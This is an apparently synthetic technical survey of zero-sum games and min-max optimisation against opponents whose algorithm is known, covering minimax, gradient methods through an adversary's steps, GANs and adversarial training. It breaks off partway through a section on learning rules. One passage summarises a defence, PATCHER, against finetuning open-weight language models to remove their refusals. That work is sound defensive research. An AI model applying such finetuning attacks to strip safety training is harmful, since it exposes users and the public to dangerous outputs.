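# Zero-sum games against an opponent whose algorithm is known

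## Zero-sum games and what knowing the opponent's algorithm adds

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-handed poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Game theory's standard advice is to choose as if the opponent will find the best possible reply. This cautious strategy secures a minimum payoff against any opponent, but it ignores what the player knows about the particular one it faces. Many opponents cannot find the best possible reply. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, and a program that bids in repeated online auctions may follow a textbook learning rule. A player who knows the opponent's procedure can sometimes do better than the cautious strategy allows, but it risks doing worse if it is wrong about the procedure.

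The player who knows, or thinks it knows, the other's algorithm is the *optimiser*. A *restricted player* is one whose algorithm belongs to a limited class, such as programs that look four moves ahead.

### Matching pennies and the value of a game

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both then show their coins. If the coins match, the optimiser wins a penny from the opponent. If they differ, the opponent wins a penny from the optimiser. The optimiser's payoffs are:

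| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Optimiser: tails | −1 | +1 |

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the optimiser shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the optimiser's average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. A *best response* is an action with the highest average payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Against $q = 0.6$, the best response is heads, with an average payoff of 0.2 a round. Against $q = 0.5$, both actions have an average payoff of 0, so both are best responses.

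Now suppose the players have to pick a single side openly, one after the other. If the optimiser goes first, the opponent shows the other side and the optimiser gets −1. If the opponent goes first, the optimiser gets +1. Mixed strategies close this gap. An optimiser who announces $p = 1/2$ averages 0 whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who announces $q = 1/2$ holds the optimiser to 0 as well. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If the matrix $M$ lists the payoffs to the optimiser, and $x$ and $y$ are the mixed strategies of the optimiser and the opponent, then

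$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top M y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top M y .$$

This is the minimax theorem, and the number on both sides is the *value* of the game. The left side cannot exceed the right, because on the left the optimiser commits first and the opponent gets to react. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when players can randomise, so committing first does not put the optimiser at a disadvantage.

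Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, derive one guarantee from each side of the minimax equation. The left side shows that the optimiser has a strategy, called its *max-min strategy*, that earns at least the value against any opponent. The right side shows that the opponent has a strategy that limits the optimiser to the value. If the opponent plays that strategy in every round, the optimiser cannot earn more than the value per round, even if it knows the opponent's algorithm completely. To *exploit* an opponent is to use knowledge of its algorithm to earn more than the value, which is possible only if the opponent does not play that strategy in every round.

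### What the cautious player gives up

Against the opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, an optimiser who plays heads and tails with equal probability earns 0 on average, while one who always plays heads earns 0.2. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calls this difference, the best response's payoff minus the game's value, the best-response gain.

A simulation shows the same loss in a larger game. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) had a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. The poacher loses 1 if they meet, and otherwise catches a rhino, worth 1, with a probability that both sides know for each site. With four sites and rhino probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ranger's max-min strategy is to visit them with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.39. Every site then gives the poacher the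 same expected payoff, about 0.10 a round. Eight poacher strategies did about equally well against this ranger over games of 1,000 rounds. Two of them could remember only ten events, so the ranger did not benefit from facing a forgetful opponent.

An opponent can also be exploitable when its long-run frequencies match the equilibrium. If it alternates heads and tails forever, it shows heads half the time, yet an optimiser who knows the pattern wins a penny every round. The opponent's guarantee depends on the optimiser being unable to predict the next coin, and counting past heads and tails is not enough to check this.

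To take advantage of a flawed opponent, a player apparently has to give up the strategy that keeps it safe, a trade-off economists have argued over at least since Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 paper on the "reluctant duelist". In matching pennies, suppose the optimiser plays heads with probability $p > 1/2$, and let $d = 2p-1$. It earns $0.2d$ a round from the opponent that plays heads 60% of the time. If that opponent notices and switches to tails for good, the optimiser loses $d$ a round, five times as much.

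*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) studies rules that mark some of each player's actions as plausible, subject to two conditions. A player's plausible actions must all be best responses to the same belief about the other player, and they must stay plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. In almost all zero-sum games, the plausible actions are then exactly those that the players use in equilibrium, the pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The conditions don't fix how often a player chooses each action. A player may therefore favour heads in matching pennies, where the equilibrium uses both sides of the coin, but may never use an action that the equilibrium leaves out. This limit applies only if the opponent also plays best responses to some belief. An optimiser who knows that the opponent's algorithm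 does something worse can have good reason to pick an action that no equilibrium contains.

### Replacing the best reply with an algorithm

Many contests have no short list of actions, and researchers write them as a min-max problem:

$$\min_x \max_y \; f(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the optimiser's choice, $y$ is the opponent's reply and $f$ is the optimiser's cost, which the opponent tries to push up. When training a classifier to withstand attack, for example, $x$ is the classifier's settings and $y$ is the disturbance that an attacker adds to its input. The optimiser commits to $x$ first, and the opponent sees $x$ before replying. This order matters because min-max and max-min can differ. They are equal when $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ (roughly, one valley for the minimiser and one hill for the maximiser), but they can differ for other functions, as they do in matching pennies when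 whoever moves first must openly show a single coin.

The maximum in this formula stands for a perfect reply, and for a complicated $f$ nobody may be able to compute one. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, start from the fact that maximising a function with many hills is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows a method that solves every such problem in reasonable time. A maximiser on a computing budget runs some algorithm $A$ instead, and its reply to $x$ is the output $A(x)$. The optimiser then faces a different problem:

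$$\min_x \; f(x, A(x)).$$

Its solution can never be worse for the optimiser than the min-max value. Let $x^*$ be the cautious choice, the one that solves the original problem, and let $V$ be its worst-case cost. The output $A(x^*)$ is only one of the replies open to the maximiser, so $f(x^*, A(x^*))$ is at most $V$. The minimum over all $x$ is at most what $x^*$ achieves. Together,

$$\min_x f(x,A(x)) \;\le\; f(x^*, A(x^*)) \;\le\; \max_y f(x^*, y) \;=\; V .$$

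The chain also separates two sources of gain. The gap in the right-hand inequality is what the optimiser gains by keeping the cautious choice when the maximiser misses the best reply to it. The gap in the left-hand inequality is the further gain from moving to a choice where the maximiser does even worse, and only this gain requires knowledge of $A$. Both gains are zero if the maximiser's reply to every $x$ gives the optimiser a loss of at least $V$, which can happen even when the maximiser is quite poor.

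### Two plans

Suppose the optimiser must choose between two plans. Under plan *a*, the cost has an easily found local peak of 2 and a hidden peak of 10. Under plan *b*, it has a single peak of 5.

| | Maximiser finds only local peaks | Perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Plan *a* | 2 | 10 |
| Plan *b* | 5 | 5 |

Against a perfect maximiser, the right choice is plan *b*, which costs 5. A hill climber starts near the local peak, takes small steps that raise the cost, and stops when no small step helps. Plan *a* costs 2 against it, 3 less than plan *b*, so *a* is the right choice. If the optimiser has misjudged the maximiser and the maximiser finds the hidden peak, plan *a* costs 10, which is 5 more than plan *b* would have cost.

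An optimiser who is unsure whether the maximiser will miss the hidden peak can assign that outcome a probability $m$. Plan *a* then has an average loss of $2m + 10(1-m)$, which is below plan *b*'s loss of 5 only when $m$ exceeds 5/8. Suppose the maximiser is a hill climber that starts from random points, has one chance in ten of reaching the hidden peak on each climb, and keeps the best result. With four climbs it misses the peak about 66% of the time, and plan *a* is the better choice, with an average loss of about 4.8. With a fifth climb, the chance of a miss falls to 59% and the average loss rises to about 5.3, so plan *b* is better. The optimiser therefore needs to know fairly exactly how much computing the opponent will use, as well as what kind of algorithm it runs.

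### Repeated games and the sign convention

When the players meet many times, the opponent's algorithm can react to past moves. A *learner* is a restricted player who picks each move by applying a learning rule to past play, so the optimiser's present moves can shape the learner's later replies. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until the other person agrees to play for money. An optimiser that always takes the best payoff of the current round may therefore miss the best plan for the whole game.

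The optimiser's *surplus* is its total payoff over $T$ rounds minus $T$ times the value. The optimiser's best plan against a known learner has an expected surplus of at least zero, because it could play its max-min strategy in every round.

The two settings use opposite sign conventions. In min-max problems, the optimiser minimises its cost $f$ and the restricted player maximises it. In repeated games, all payoffs are the optimiser's, as in Assos and colleagues' treatment, so the optimiser maximises. Setting $f(x,y) = -x^\top M y$ turns matching pennies into a min-max problem, where a low cost corresponds to a high value for the optimiser in the original game.

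### Three kinds of restriction, and Simon's question

An opponent may lack the computation to maximise, as the hill climber does. This is common in practice. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives the example of an adversary that takes only a few gradient steps, which are small moves in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Fiez and colleagues show how to play against such opponents when their algorithms are smooth, meaning that a small change in $x$ changes the reply only a little.

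A fixed learning rule also restricts an opponent, even one with all the computing power it needs, because the rule ties its next move to what has happened so far. An optimiser who knows the rule can predict that move or the probabilities behind it. How much this helps the optimiser depends largely on the rule's regret, the amount by which the learner's payoff falls short of what its best single action would have earned in hindsight.

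Limited memory restricts even a player who could otherwise calculate anything. Theorists usually model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. The opponent who alternates heads and tails needs two states.

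The study of limited reasoners is older than most of this work. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing the perfectly calculating "economic man" with a chooser who reasons within the limits of its information and computing power. He later called this idea "bounded rationality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. One of Simon's simplifications is close to $A(x)$, because the chooser maximises over the alternatives it considers, which may be only some of those available. He tried a procedure of this sort on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but by looking first for clearly won positions he needed to examine fewer than 100.

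Simon studies how a player who examines those hundred lines copes, and when an option is good enough for that player to stop searching. Liu and Halpern, too, mainly ask how well players with little memory do and whether their habits make sense given the limit. The optimiser instead plays against the limited player, and wants to know which positions to steer towards when the opponent will look at only those hundred lines. Within the literature on bounded rationality, level-$k$ thinking comes nearest to this. A level-0 player follows some naive strategy, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, and so on. But researchers mostly use the levels to describe how people reason about one another, and a level-1 player's belief about its opponent may be false.

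## Minimising against the maximiser's algorithm instead of its best reply

A minimiser who knows that the maximiser runs algorithm $A$ faces the problem $\min_x f(x, A(x))$, which can still be hard. A slight change in $x$ may lead $A$ to a different local maximum, so that $f(x, A(x))$ jumps and has no gradient there for descent to follow. Fiez and colleagues identify a class of algorithms whose replies do not jump as $x$ changes, and show how a minimiser can use gradient descent against them.

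### A maximiser with several algorithms

In their framework the maximiser has $k$ algorithms, $A_1, \dots, A_k$. It sees $x$, runs all of them and plays whichever reply costs the optimiser most. Each algorithm also takes a random seed $z_i$, which can set its starting point and the order in which it goes through the data. The optimiser minimises its average cost,

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{i} f\big(x, A_i(x, z_i)\big)\Big].$$

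The $k$ algorithms can be one program run with different seeds. A hill climber that climbs from four random points and keeps the best result counts as four algorithms.

An algorithm is *smooth* if there are constants $G'$ and $L'$ such that, for every seed $z$ and every pair of choices $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\|A(x_1,z) - A(x_2,z)\| \le G'\|x_1 - x_2\|, \qquad \|DA(x_1,z) - DA(x_2,z)\| \le L'\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

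Here $DA$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how fast each coordinate of the reply changes with each coordinate of $x$. The condition on $G'$ rules out jumps in the reply, and the condition on $L'$ rules out sudden changes in how fast the reply moves. The function $f$ must also be bounded, with slope at most $G$, curvature at most $L$, and curvature that changes gradually. Under these assumptions, $f(x, A_i(x,z_i))$ has slope at most $G(1+G')$ and curvature at most $L(1+G')^2 + GL'$.

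Taking the largest of $k$ such functions creates kinks wherever the best algorithm changes. These kinks always bend upwards, like the one in $|x|$, which is the larger of $x$ and $-x$. Gradient methods can handle kinks of that shape.

### The total gradient and the partial gradient

For a single algorithm, the chain rule gives the slope of the optimiser's cost:

$$\nabla f(x, A(x)) = \underbrace{\nabla_x f(x, A(x))}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{DA(x)\,\nabla_y f(x, A(x))}_{\text{reaction term}} .$$

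The direct term is the effect of changing $x$ while the maximiser's answer stays fixed. The reaction term is the effect of the answer changing in response. Their sum is the *total gradient*. The *partial gradient* is the direct term alone, so an optimiser that follows it treats the maximiser's answer as independent of $x$.

The two gradients agree when the maximiser reaches a local maximum, because $\nabla_y f$ is zero there. Dropping the reaction term is therefore harmless in the textbook problem with a perfect maximiser, as long as its best reply doesn't jump. It becomes a mistake when the maximiser stops short of a maximum, which is the case that matters here.

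To compute the Jacobian, suppose that the maximiser takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent, $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x, y_t)$, from a start $y_0$ that doesn't depend on $x$. Differentiating each step with respect to $x$ gives

$$Dy_{t+1} = \big(I + \eta \nabla^2_{yy} f\big)\, Dy_t + \eta \nabla^2_{yx} f, \qquad Dy_0 = 0,$$

and $DA(x)$ is $Dy_T$. Standard software does this automatically, and the total gradient costs at most about twice as much as running the maximiser and evaluating the cost.

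In practice, many people drop the reaction term. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attack by training it on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered, and it normally uses the partial gradient. The method in *ExGrad* (2026) still treats the attack's output as a constant when it updates the classifier.

### The Dirac-GAN by hand

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces imitations of real data, and a discriminator tries to tell the imitations from the real thing. The Dirac-GAN reduces each network to one number. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its output at a point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives each point $x$ the score $-\omega x$. The generator is the optimiser, with cost

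$$f(\theta, \omega) = -\log\big(1 + e^{-\theta\omega}\big) - \log 2 .$$

Its imitation is perfect at $\theta = 0$.

The usual training method updates both numbers at once, each along its own gradient, and it fails here. Near the origin, the slope of $f$ is about $\omega/2$ in $\theta$ and $\theta/2$ in $\omega$. One simultaneous step of size $\eta$ therefore changes $(\theta, \omega)$ to $(\theta - \eta\omega/2,\; \omega + \eta\theta/2)$, which multiplies $\theta^2 + \omega^2$ by $1 + \eta^2/4$. With repeated steps, $(\theta, \omega)$ spirals slowly away from the origin.

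Now let the discriminator start from $\omega = 0$ each time and take one ascent step. The slope of $f$ in $\omega$ at that point is $\theta/2$, so the reply is $A(\theta) = \eta\theta/2$. Write $s = 1/(1+e^{\theta\omega})$, with $\omega$ set to this reply. The two terms are

$$\text{direct: } \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \omega s = \frac{\eta\theta}{2}s, \qquad \text{reaction: } DA\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\theta s = \frac{\eta\theta}{2}s .$$

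The two terms of the total gradient are equal, so it is exactly twice the partial gradient. With $\eta = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, the partial gradient is about 0.19 and the total gradient about 0.38. Both push $\theta$ towards 0 without circling, because the discriminator no longer keeps its old position from one round to the next.

An optimiser could make up for this by doubling its step size, so the example understates what the reaction term can do. In problems with many coordinates, the reaction term can also point in a different direction from the direct term, and then no change in step size can make up for leaving it out.

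### What the theory guarantees

Against randomised algorithms, the optimiser draws the seeds, finds the algorithm that did best and takes a step down the total gradient for that algorithm. Fiez and colleagues prove that this reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate stationary point after a number of steps of order $\epsilon^{-4}$. An approximate stationary point is a point $x$ close to one where the slope of $g$ is at most $\epsilon$. The definition doesn't require a small slope at $x$ itself because $g$ can have kinks. For example, $|x|$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at its minimum, so a test for a small slope would reject points right next to the minimum.

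If all the maximiser's algorithms are deterministic, a faster method works. At each step it minimises $g$ plus a penalty for moving far from the current $x$. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of gradient computations is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$, or of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ times a polynomial in $k$, depending on how the optimiser solves that inner problem.

Cycling disappears for the same reason as in the Dirac-GAN. The maximiser restarts for every $x$, so $g$ is a fixed function of $x$ and the optimiser just descends it. The deterministic method never raises $g$, and stochastic descent almost never raises a smoothed version of $g$ on average.

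Neither method is guaranteed to find the lowest point of $g$, though. Knowing the algorithm can't hurt an optimiser who finds the global minimum of $f(x,A(x))$, but descent may stop at a local minimum whose value is above the min-max value. The deterministic method never raises $g$, so an optimiser who starts it from the cautious choice ends up doing at least as well against that maximiser as the cautious choice would. For a complicated $f$, however, the cautious choice usually can't be computed.

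The constants in these bounds can also be enormous. By the formula for $Dy_{t+1}$, each ascent step can multiply the size of the Jacobian by up to $1+\eta L$ and add up to $\eta L$, so after $T$ steps the bound on $G'$ is $(1+\eta L)^T$. This growth comes from valleys. If the maximiser starts near the floor between two hills, a tiny change in $x$ shifts its position slightly, and the upward curvature enlarges that shift at every step. The bound on $L'$ grows like the square of $(1+\eta L)^T$, and the bound on the number of stochastic descent steps grows like its fourth power. With $\eta L = 0.1$, that fourth power is about 45 for ten ascent steps and about $4 \times 10^{16}$ for a hundred.

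The bound is better when $f$ is concave in $y$. Later steps then cannot enlarge a shift in $y$, and $G'$ is at most $\eta L T$. If $f$ curves downwards in $y$ by at least $\alpha$ everywhere, $G'$ is at most $L/\alpha$ however many steps the maximiser takes. Fiez and colleagues expect the exponential case to be rare in practice. They tested an image classifier at four stages of its training, with attacks of 20 to 100 steps, and the size of the total gradient did not grow exponentially.

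Projection is a more serious gap in the theory. Many maximisers have to stay inside an allowed set, such as disturbances too small for a person to notice, and after each step they move back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose $f(x,y) = xy$ with $x$ between 0 and 10 and $y$ between 0 and 1. One projected ascent step from $y = 0$ gives $y = \min(1, \eta x)$, so the minimiser's objective is $\eta x^2$ up to $x = 1/\eta$ and $x$ beyond it. The slope climbs to 2, then drops to 1 at $x = 1/\eta$, which is inside the allowed range when $\eta > 1/10$. This kink bends downwards, the opposite way from the kinks that arise when the maximiser switches algorithms. The convergence proofs don't cover it, so they leave out standard adversarial training, which uses projection and is the best-known application of the idea.

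### Small experiments from 2021 and a larger one from 2026

Fiez and colleagues tested their method on three problems. For the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator started from a random $\omega$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and took ten ascent steps with $\eta = 0.01$. The generator moved steadily to $\theta = 0$ with either gradient, but more slowly with the partial gradient.

In a variant of this test, the discriminator's start lay between −0.5 and 1 and it took 100 steps. The generator settled away from 0, the correct value, with both gradients, though the total gradient brought it much closer. A rough calculation explains this using the starting value's new average of $0.25$. If we replace the logistic curve by its slope at zero, the generator's average cost is a constant plus $0.125\,\theta + \eta T \theta^2/4$. With $\eta T = 1$ this is lowest at about $\theta = -0.25$, while the partial gradient vanishes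 only at about $\theta = -0.5$. The total gradient therefore finds the choice that minimises the generator's average cost against this discriminator, but that choice exploits the discriminator's lopsided start and doesn't imitate the data faithfully. With 1,000 steps the same calculation puts both stopping points within 0.05 of zero, and in the experiment both gradients reached the correct value.

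The second problem was to imitate eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. GANs often produce only one or a few of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse. The discriminator started from a fresh random initialisation each time and took 15 steps. In all ten runs, the generator covered all eight clusters after 150,000 updates. When the discriminator used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, only seven runs in ten gave a reasonable result.

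The third test was adversarial training on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The attack during training took ten ascent steps of size 4, without projection. Fiez and colleagues then attacked the trained classifiers with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps of the same size, with other step sizes, and with Adam. Averaged over five runs, classifiers trained on the total gradient were more accurate under attack than those trained on the partial gradient, and both were much more accurate than classifiers trained the ordinary way.

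These tests are small. All of them together took about half a day on two consumer graphics cards.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) reports a much larger experiment on a related problem. When a company publishes the weights of a language model, anyone can download the model and retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The defender is the optimiser, and the attacker's retraining run is the known algorithm. The game isn't quite zero-sum, because the attacker lowers the model's error on harmful answers while the defender wants a low error on safe ones.

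The defence, called PATCHER, simulates 300 steps of the attack and records how far the weights moved. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to answer safely even with that displacement added to its weights, and repeats the loop 15 times. In the main test, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the real attacker retrained all the weights for 2,000 steps. Afterwards the model gave fully harmful answers to 18% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. On two other benchmarks the rate was 18% instead of 39%, and 27% instead of 59%. Further tests used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

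PATCHER uses the partial gradient. It holds the displacement fixed while it updates the model, so its success shows the value of simulating a long attack and says little about the Jacobian. The paper does bound the resulting error. If the attacker runs $T_{\text{test}}$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and the defender simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ of them, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

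$$\eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and $G$ here bounds the ratio between the sizes of their gradients. Simulating the full attack removes the part with $M_+$. The part with $M_-$ is the price of ignoring the Jacobian, and it grows with the length of the attack however well the defender simulates it. The bound is only a guide to the experiments, which used a variant of Adam for training.

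On the first benchmark, the harmful-answer rate rose as the defender held the displacement fixed for longer, from 9% with a refresh every 200 steps to 11% at 500 steps and 18% at 1,000.

### Other models of a weak maximiser

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) had already used the total gradient to train GANs. The generator simulates $K$ further ascent steps by the discriminator and differentiates through them. With $K = 0$ this is ordinary GAN training, and as $K$ grows it approaches training against the best reply. The reaction term matters only between these extremes, because at $K = 0$ the discriminator doesn't move, and in the limit of large $K$ it sits at a peak where $\nabla_y f$ is zero.

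They also explain why the term helps with mode collapse. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator's best move is to put all its output on the single point that the discriminator rates most real. The reaction term discourages this by accounting for how the discriminator will then learn to rate that point as fake. In one test with 1,000 possible kinds of image, a generator facing a small discriminator produced about 31 kinds without unrolling and about 327 with ten unrolling steps. With a discriminator twice that size, the numbers were 628 and 817.

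Metz and colleagues' discriminator keeps its settings between rounds, whereas the one in Fiez and colleagues' framework restarts from scratch. The generator's move therefore also affects the discriminator in later rounds, which is a step towards shaping a gradient learner over many rounds. Because the discriminator's settings carry over, the generator is also no longer descending a fixed function, and Metz and colleagues prove no convergence result.

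*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) assumes only that the maximiser climbs, so the optimiser need not know the exact algorithm. From its current position $y$, the maximiser can follow any path along which the cost keeps rising fast enough or curving upwards enough. Let $h(x,y)$ be the highest cost it can reach this way. A *greedy adversarial equilibrium* is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ in which $y^*$ is approximately a local peak of $f(x^*,\cdot)$ and $x^*$ is approximately a local minimum of $h(\cdot, y^*)$.

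The function $f(x,y) = \sin(x+y)$ has equilibria in the greedy version but none under an older solution concept, the local min-max point, where neither player can gain by a moderate move while the other stands still. Whenever the maximiser is at a peak, the minimiser can lower $f$ by moving off it. In the greedy version, the minimiser knows that the maximiser would climb straight back to a value of 1, so moving gains nothing and every peak is an equilibrium.

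Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that such a pair exists for every bounded $f$ whose curvature changes gradually, and give an algorithm that finds one in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension. The main difficulty is that $h$ can jump even when $f$ is smooth. In one of their examples, $h$ changes by 0.77 as $x$ crosses a line, because the best path then leads to a different peak. They handle the jumps by averaging a capped version of $h$ over small random shifts of $x$.

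The equilibrium holds against gradient ascent and noisy versions of it, as long as the algorithm stops once it reaches a peak. A maximiser already at a peak gains nothing from a wider choice of climbing algorithms, so the optimiser still has no reason to move. The argument fails for simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a local peak.

Their algorithm needs second derivatives and slows down as the number of variables grows. Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020), in *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization*, avoid both problems by accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium. The optimiser proposes a random change to $x$, runs the maximiser's gradient ascent until the slope is small, and keeps the change if the cost has then fallen. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that raises the cost. The number of gradient evaluations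 doesn't depend on the number of variables.

The function $f(x,y) = -3x^2 - y^2 + 4xy$ shows why waiting for the maximiser's response matters. The best reply to $x$ is $y = 2x$, which leaves the minimiser with a loss of $x^2$, so its best choice is $x = 0$. Simultaneous gradient steps with equal step sizes diverge from that solution, but Keswani and colleagues' method finds it.

| Model of the maximiser | Where it starts | What the optimiser must know | Guarantee |
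|---|---|---|---|
| Fiez and colleagues | Afresh for each $x$ | The exact algorithms | Near-stationary point of $g$ |
| Metz and colleagues | Its current settings | The update rule and step size | None |
| Mangoubi and Vishnoi | Its current $y$ | That it climbs and stops at a peak | Local equilibrium, in time polynomial in the dimension |
| Keswani and colleagues | Its current $y$ | That it climbs at some minimum rate | Local equilibrium, at a cost independent of the dimension |

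Fiez and colleagues overstated their case in 2021 when they wrote that no other algorithm for general min-max problems guaranteed steady progress, since Keswani and colleagues' method also lowers the cost after each response and doesn't cycle. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) describes a method that converged on quadratic test problems in which the cost curves upwards in some of the maximiser's directions. It needed about 14,600 gradient evaluations in 3 dimensions and 9,900 in 30.

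It is hard to say which model trains GANs best. Keswani and colleagues compared methods on four clusters of points, with 20 runs each. Their GAN learned all four clusters in 14 runs, ordinary training with six discriminator steps in 4, and an unrolled GAN with six steps in none. But Metz and colleagues had covered eight clusters with ten unrolling steps, so the outcome evidently depends on the settings, and a ranking from one toy problem is weak evidence.

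### When the real maximiser is stronger than the model

One objection to this approach is that a choice of $x$ may do well against one algorithm but terribly against a better one, as in the plan with the hidden peak.

Overestimating the opponent is safer than underestimating it. If the real maximiser's reply to the chosen $x$ is no better than $A(x)$, the optimiser loses at most what it predicted. Adding a stronger algorithm to the list $A_1,\dots,A_k$ extends this guarantee to that algorithm, but it can raise $g$ and never lowers it, so it may give up some of the gain from knowing that the opponent is weak.

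Greedy equilibria have the same weakness. In one of Mangoubi and Vishnoi's examples, the cost has a low peak and a high peak in $y$. The pairs $(0,-2)$ and $(0,2)$ are both equilibria, with costs of 0.2 and 1. The choice $x = 0$ is right in both, but if the maximiser is at the low peak, the equilibrium cost is a fifth of what a perfect maximiser would reach.

The clearest real failure comes from adversarial training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that the standard attack for training image classifiers takes several projected gradient steps, and that many researchers train against a single step instead to save computing time. Sometimes the classifier then suffers *catastrophic overfitting*, in which it still resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tracks one such run, in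 which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the data. Someone measuring accuracy only against the training attack, the modelled opponent, would not have noticed the failure.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions in which a single step can push an image. The classifier can learn to handle those few directions without becoming robust in general. This happens with the partial gradient, and the total gradient might make it worse, because the reaction term rewards changes that make the known attack less effective, including changes that merely mislead it. Fiez and colleagues' MNIST classifiers showed no sign of this against attacks four times as long as the training attack, but MNIST is a much easier dataset,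 and the training attack already took ten steps.

According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting a one-step attack from a random point can prevent the collapse, and later researchers have adapted the step size or penalised abnormal examples. The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also uses a single step, but chooses its direction differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a classifier trained this way was 49.6% accurate against AutoAttack, a much stronger test than the training attack. Training took about 1.4 times as long as plain one-step training. The same training setup with the usual one-step attack collapsed on one of three random seeds, even though it included a random start.

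PATCHER's results support the same conclusion. With only 50 simulated steps, PATCHER gave little protection against the 2,000-step attacker. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off, so the defender didn't need to simulate the full attack.

The attacker's choice of data also mattered. PATCHER had simulated attackers who trained on one collection of harmful examples. Against an attacker who trained on a different collection, Toxic-DPO, the harmful-answer rate on the first benchmark fell only from 76% to 71%, even though PATCHER had modelled the attacker's training method well.

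## Which learning rules lose a fixed amount every round

An optimiser that can predict a learner's next move with certainty can often gain a fixed amount every round, so its total surplus grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. If the learner randomises and changes its probabilities gradually enough, the surplus per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

### A rule that the optimiser can simulate

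Under follow-the-leader, the learner plays the action that would have earned the most in total against the optimiser's past moves. The rule is sensible against an opponent whose moves are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but it does very badly against an optimiser who does the same calculation to predict the learner's next action.

In matching pennies, the learner wins a penny when the coins differ. Its total for heads rises by 1 when the optimiser shows tails and falls by 1 when the optimiser shows heads, and its total for tails does the opposite. Suppose the learner shows heads when the totals are equal.

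| Round | Learner's total for heads | Learner's total for tails | Learner shows | Optimiser shows | Optimiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | heads | heads | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | tails | tails | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | heads | heads | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | tails | tails | +1 |

The pattern repeats every two rounds, and the optimiser wins every round. The value of the game is 0, so the optimiser's surplus over $T$ rounds is $T$, the largest possible.

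The same attack works against any deterministic rule. The optimiser feeds the history into the rule, reads off the next move and shows the same side. In a general game with payoff matrix $M$, an optimiser who knows that the opponent will play column $j$ can earn $\max_i M_{ij}$. Its surplus is therefore at least

$$T\Big(\min_j \max_i M_{ij} - V\Big),$$

where $V$ is the value. The bracket is 1 in matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors. It is zero only when the opponent has a single action that holds the optimiser to the value, and an opponent with such an action can safely play it forever.

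### Five habits that lose almost every round

The optimiser can often win with much less information. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, study an optimiser who knows the opponent's habit but not the payoff matrix, and who sees only the opponent's moves, never the result of a round. The opponent knows the matrix. The games are symmetric, each round is a win, a loss or a tie, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one.

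Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz showed in 2010 that a player with this little information can roughly break even. The player does this by playing, for every pair of actions, the first against the second about as often as the second against the first. Blum and Dutz show that the player can win nearly every round against an opponent with any of five deterministic habits.

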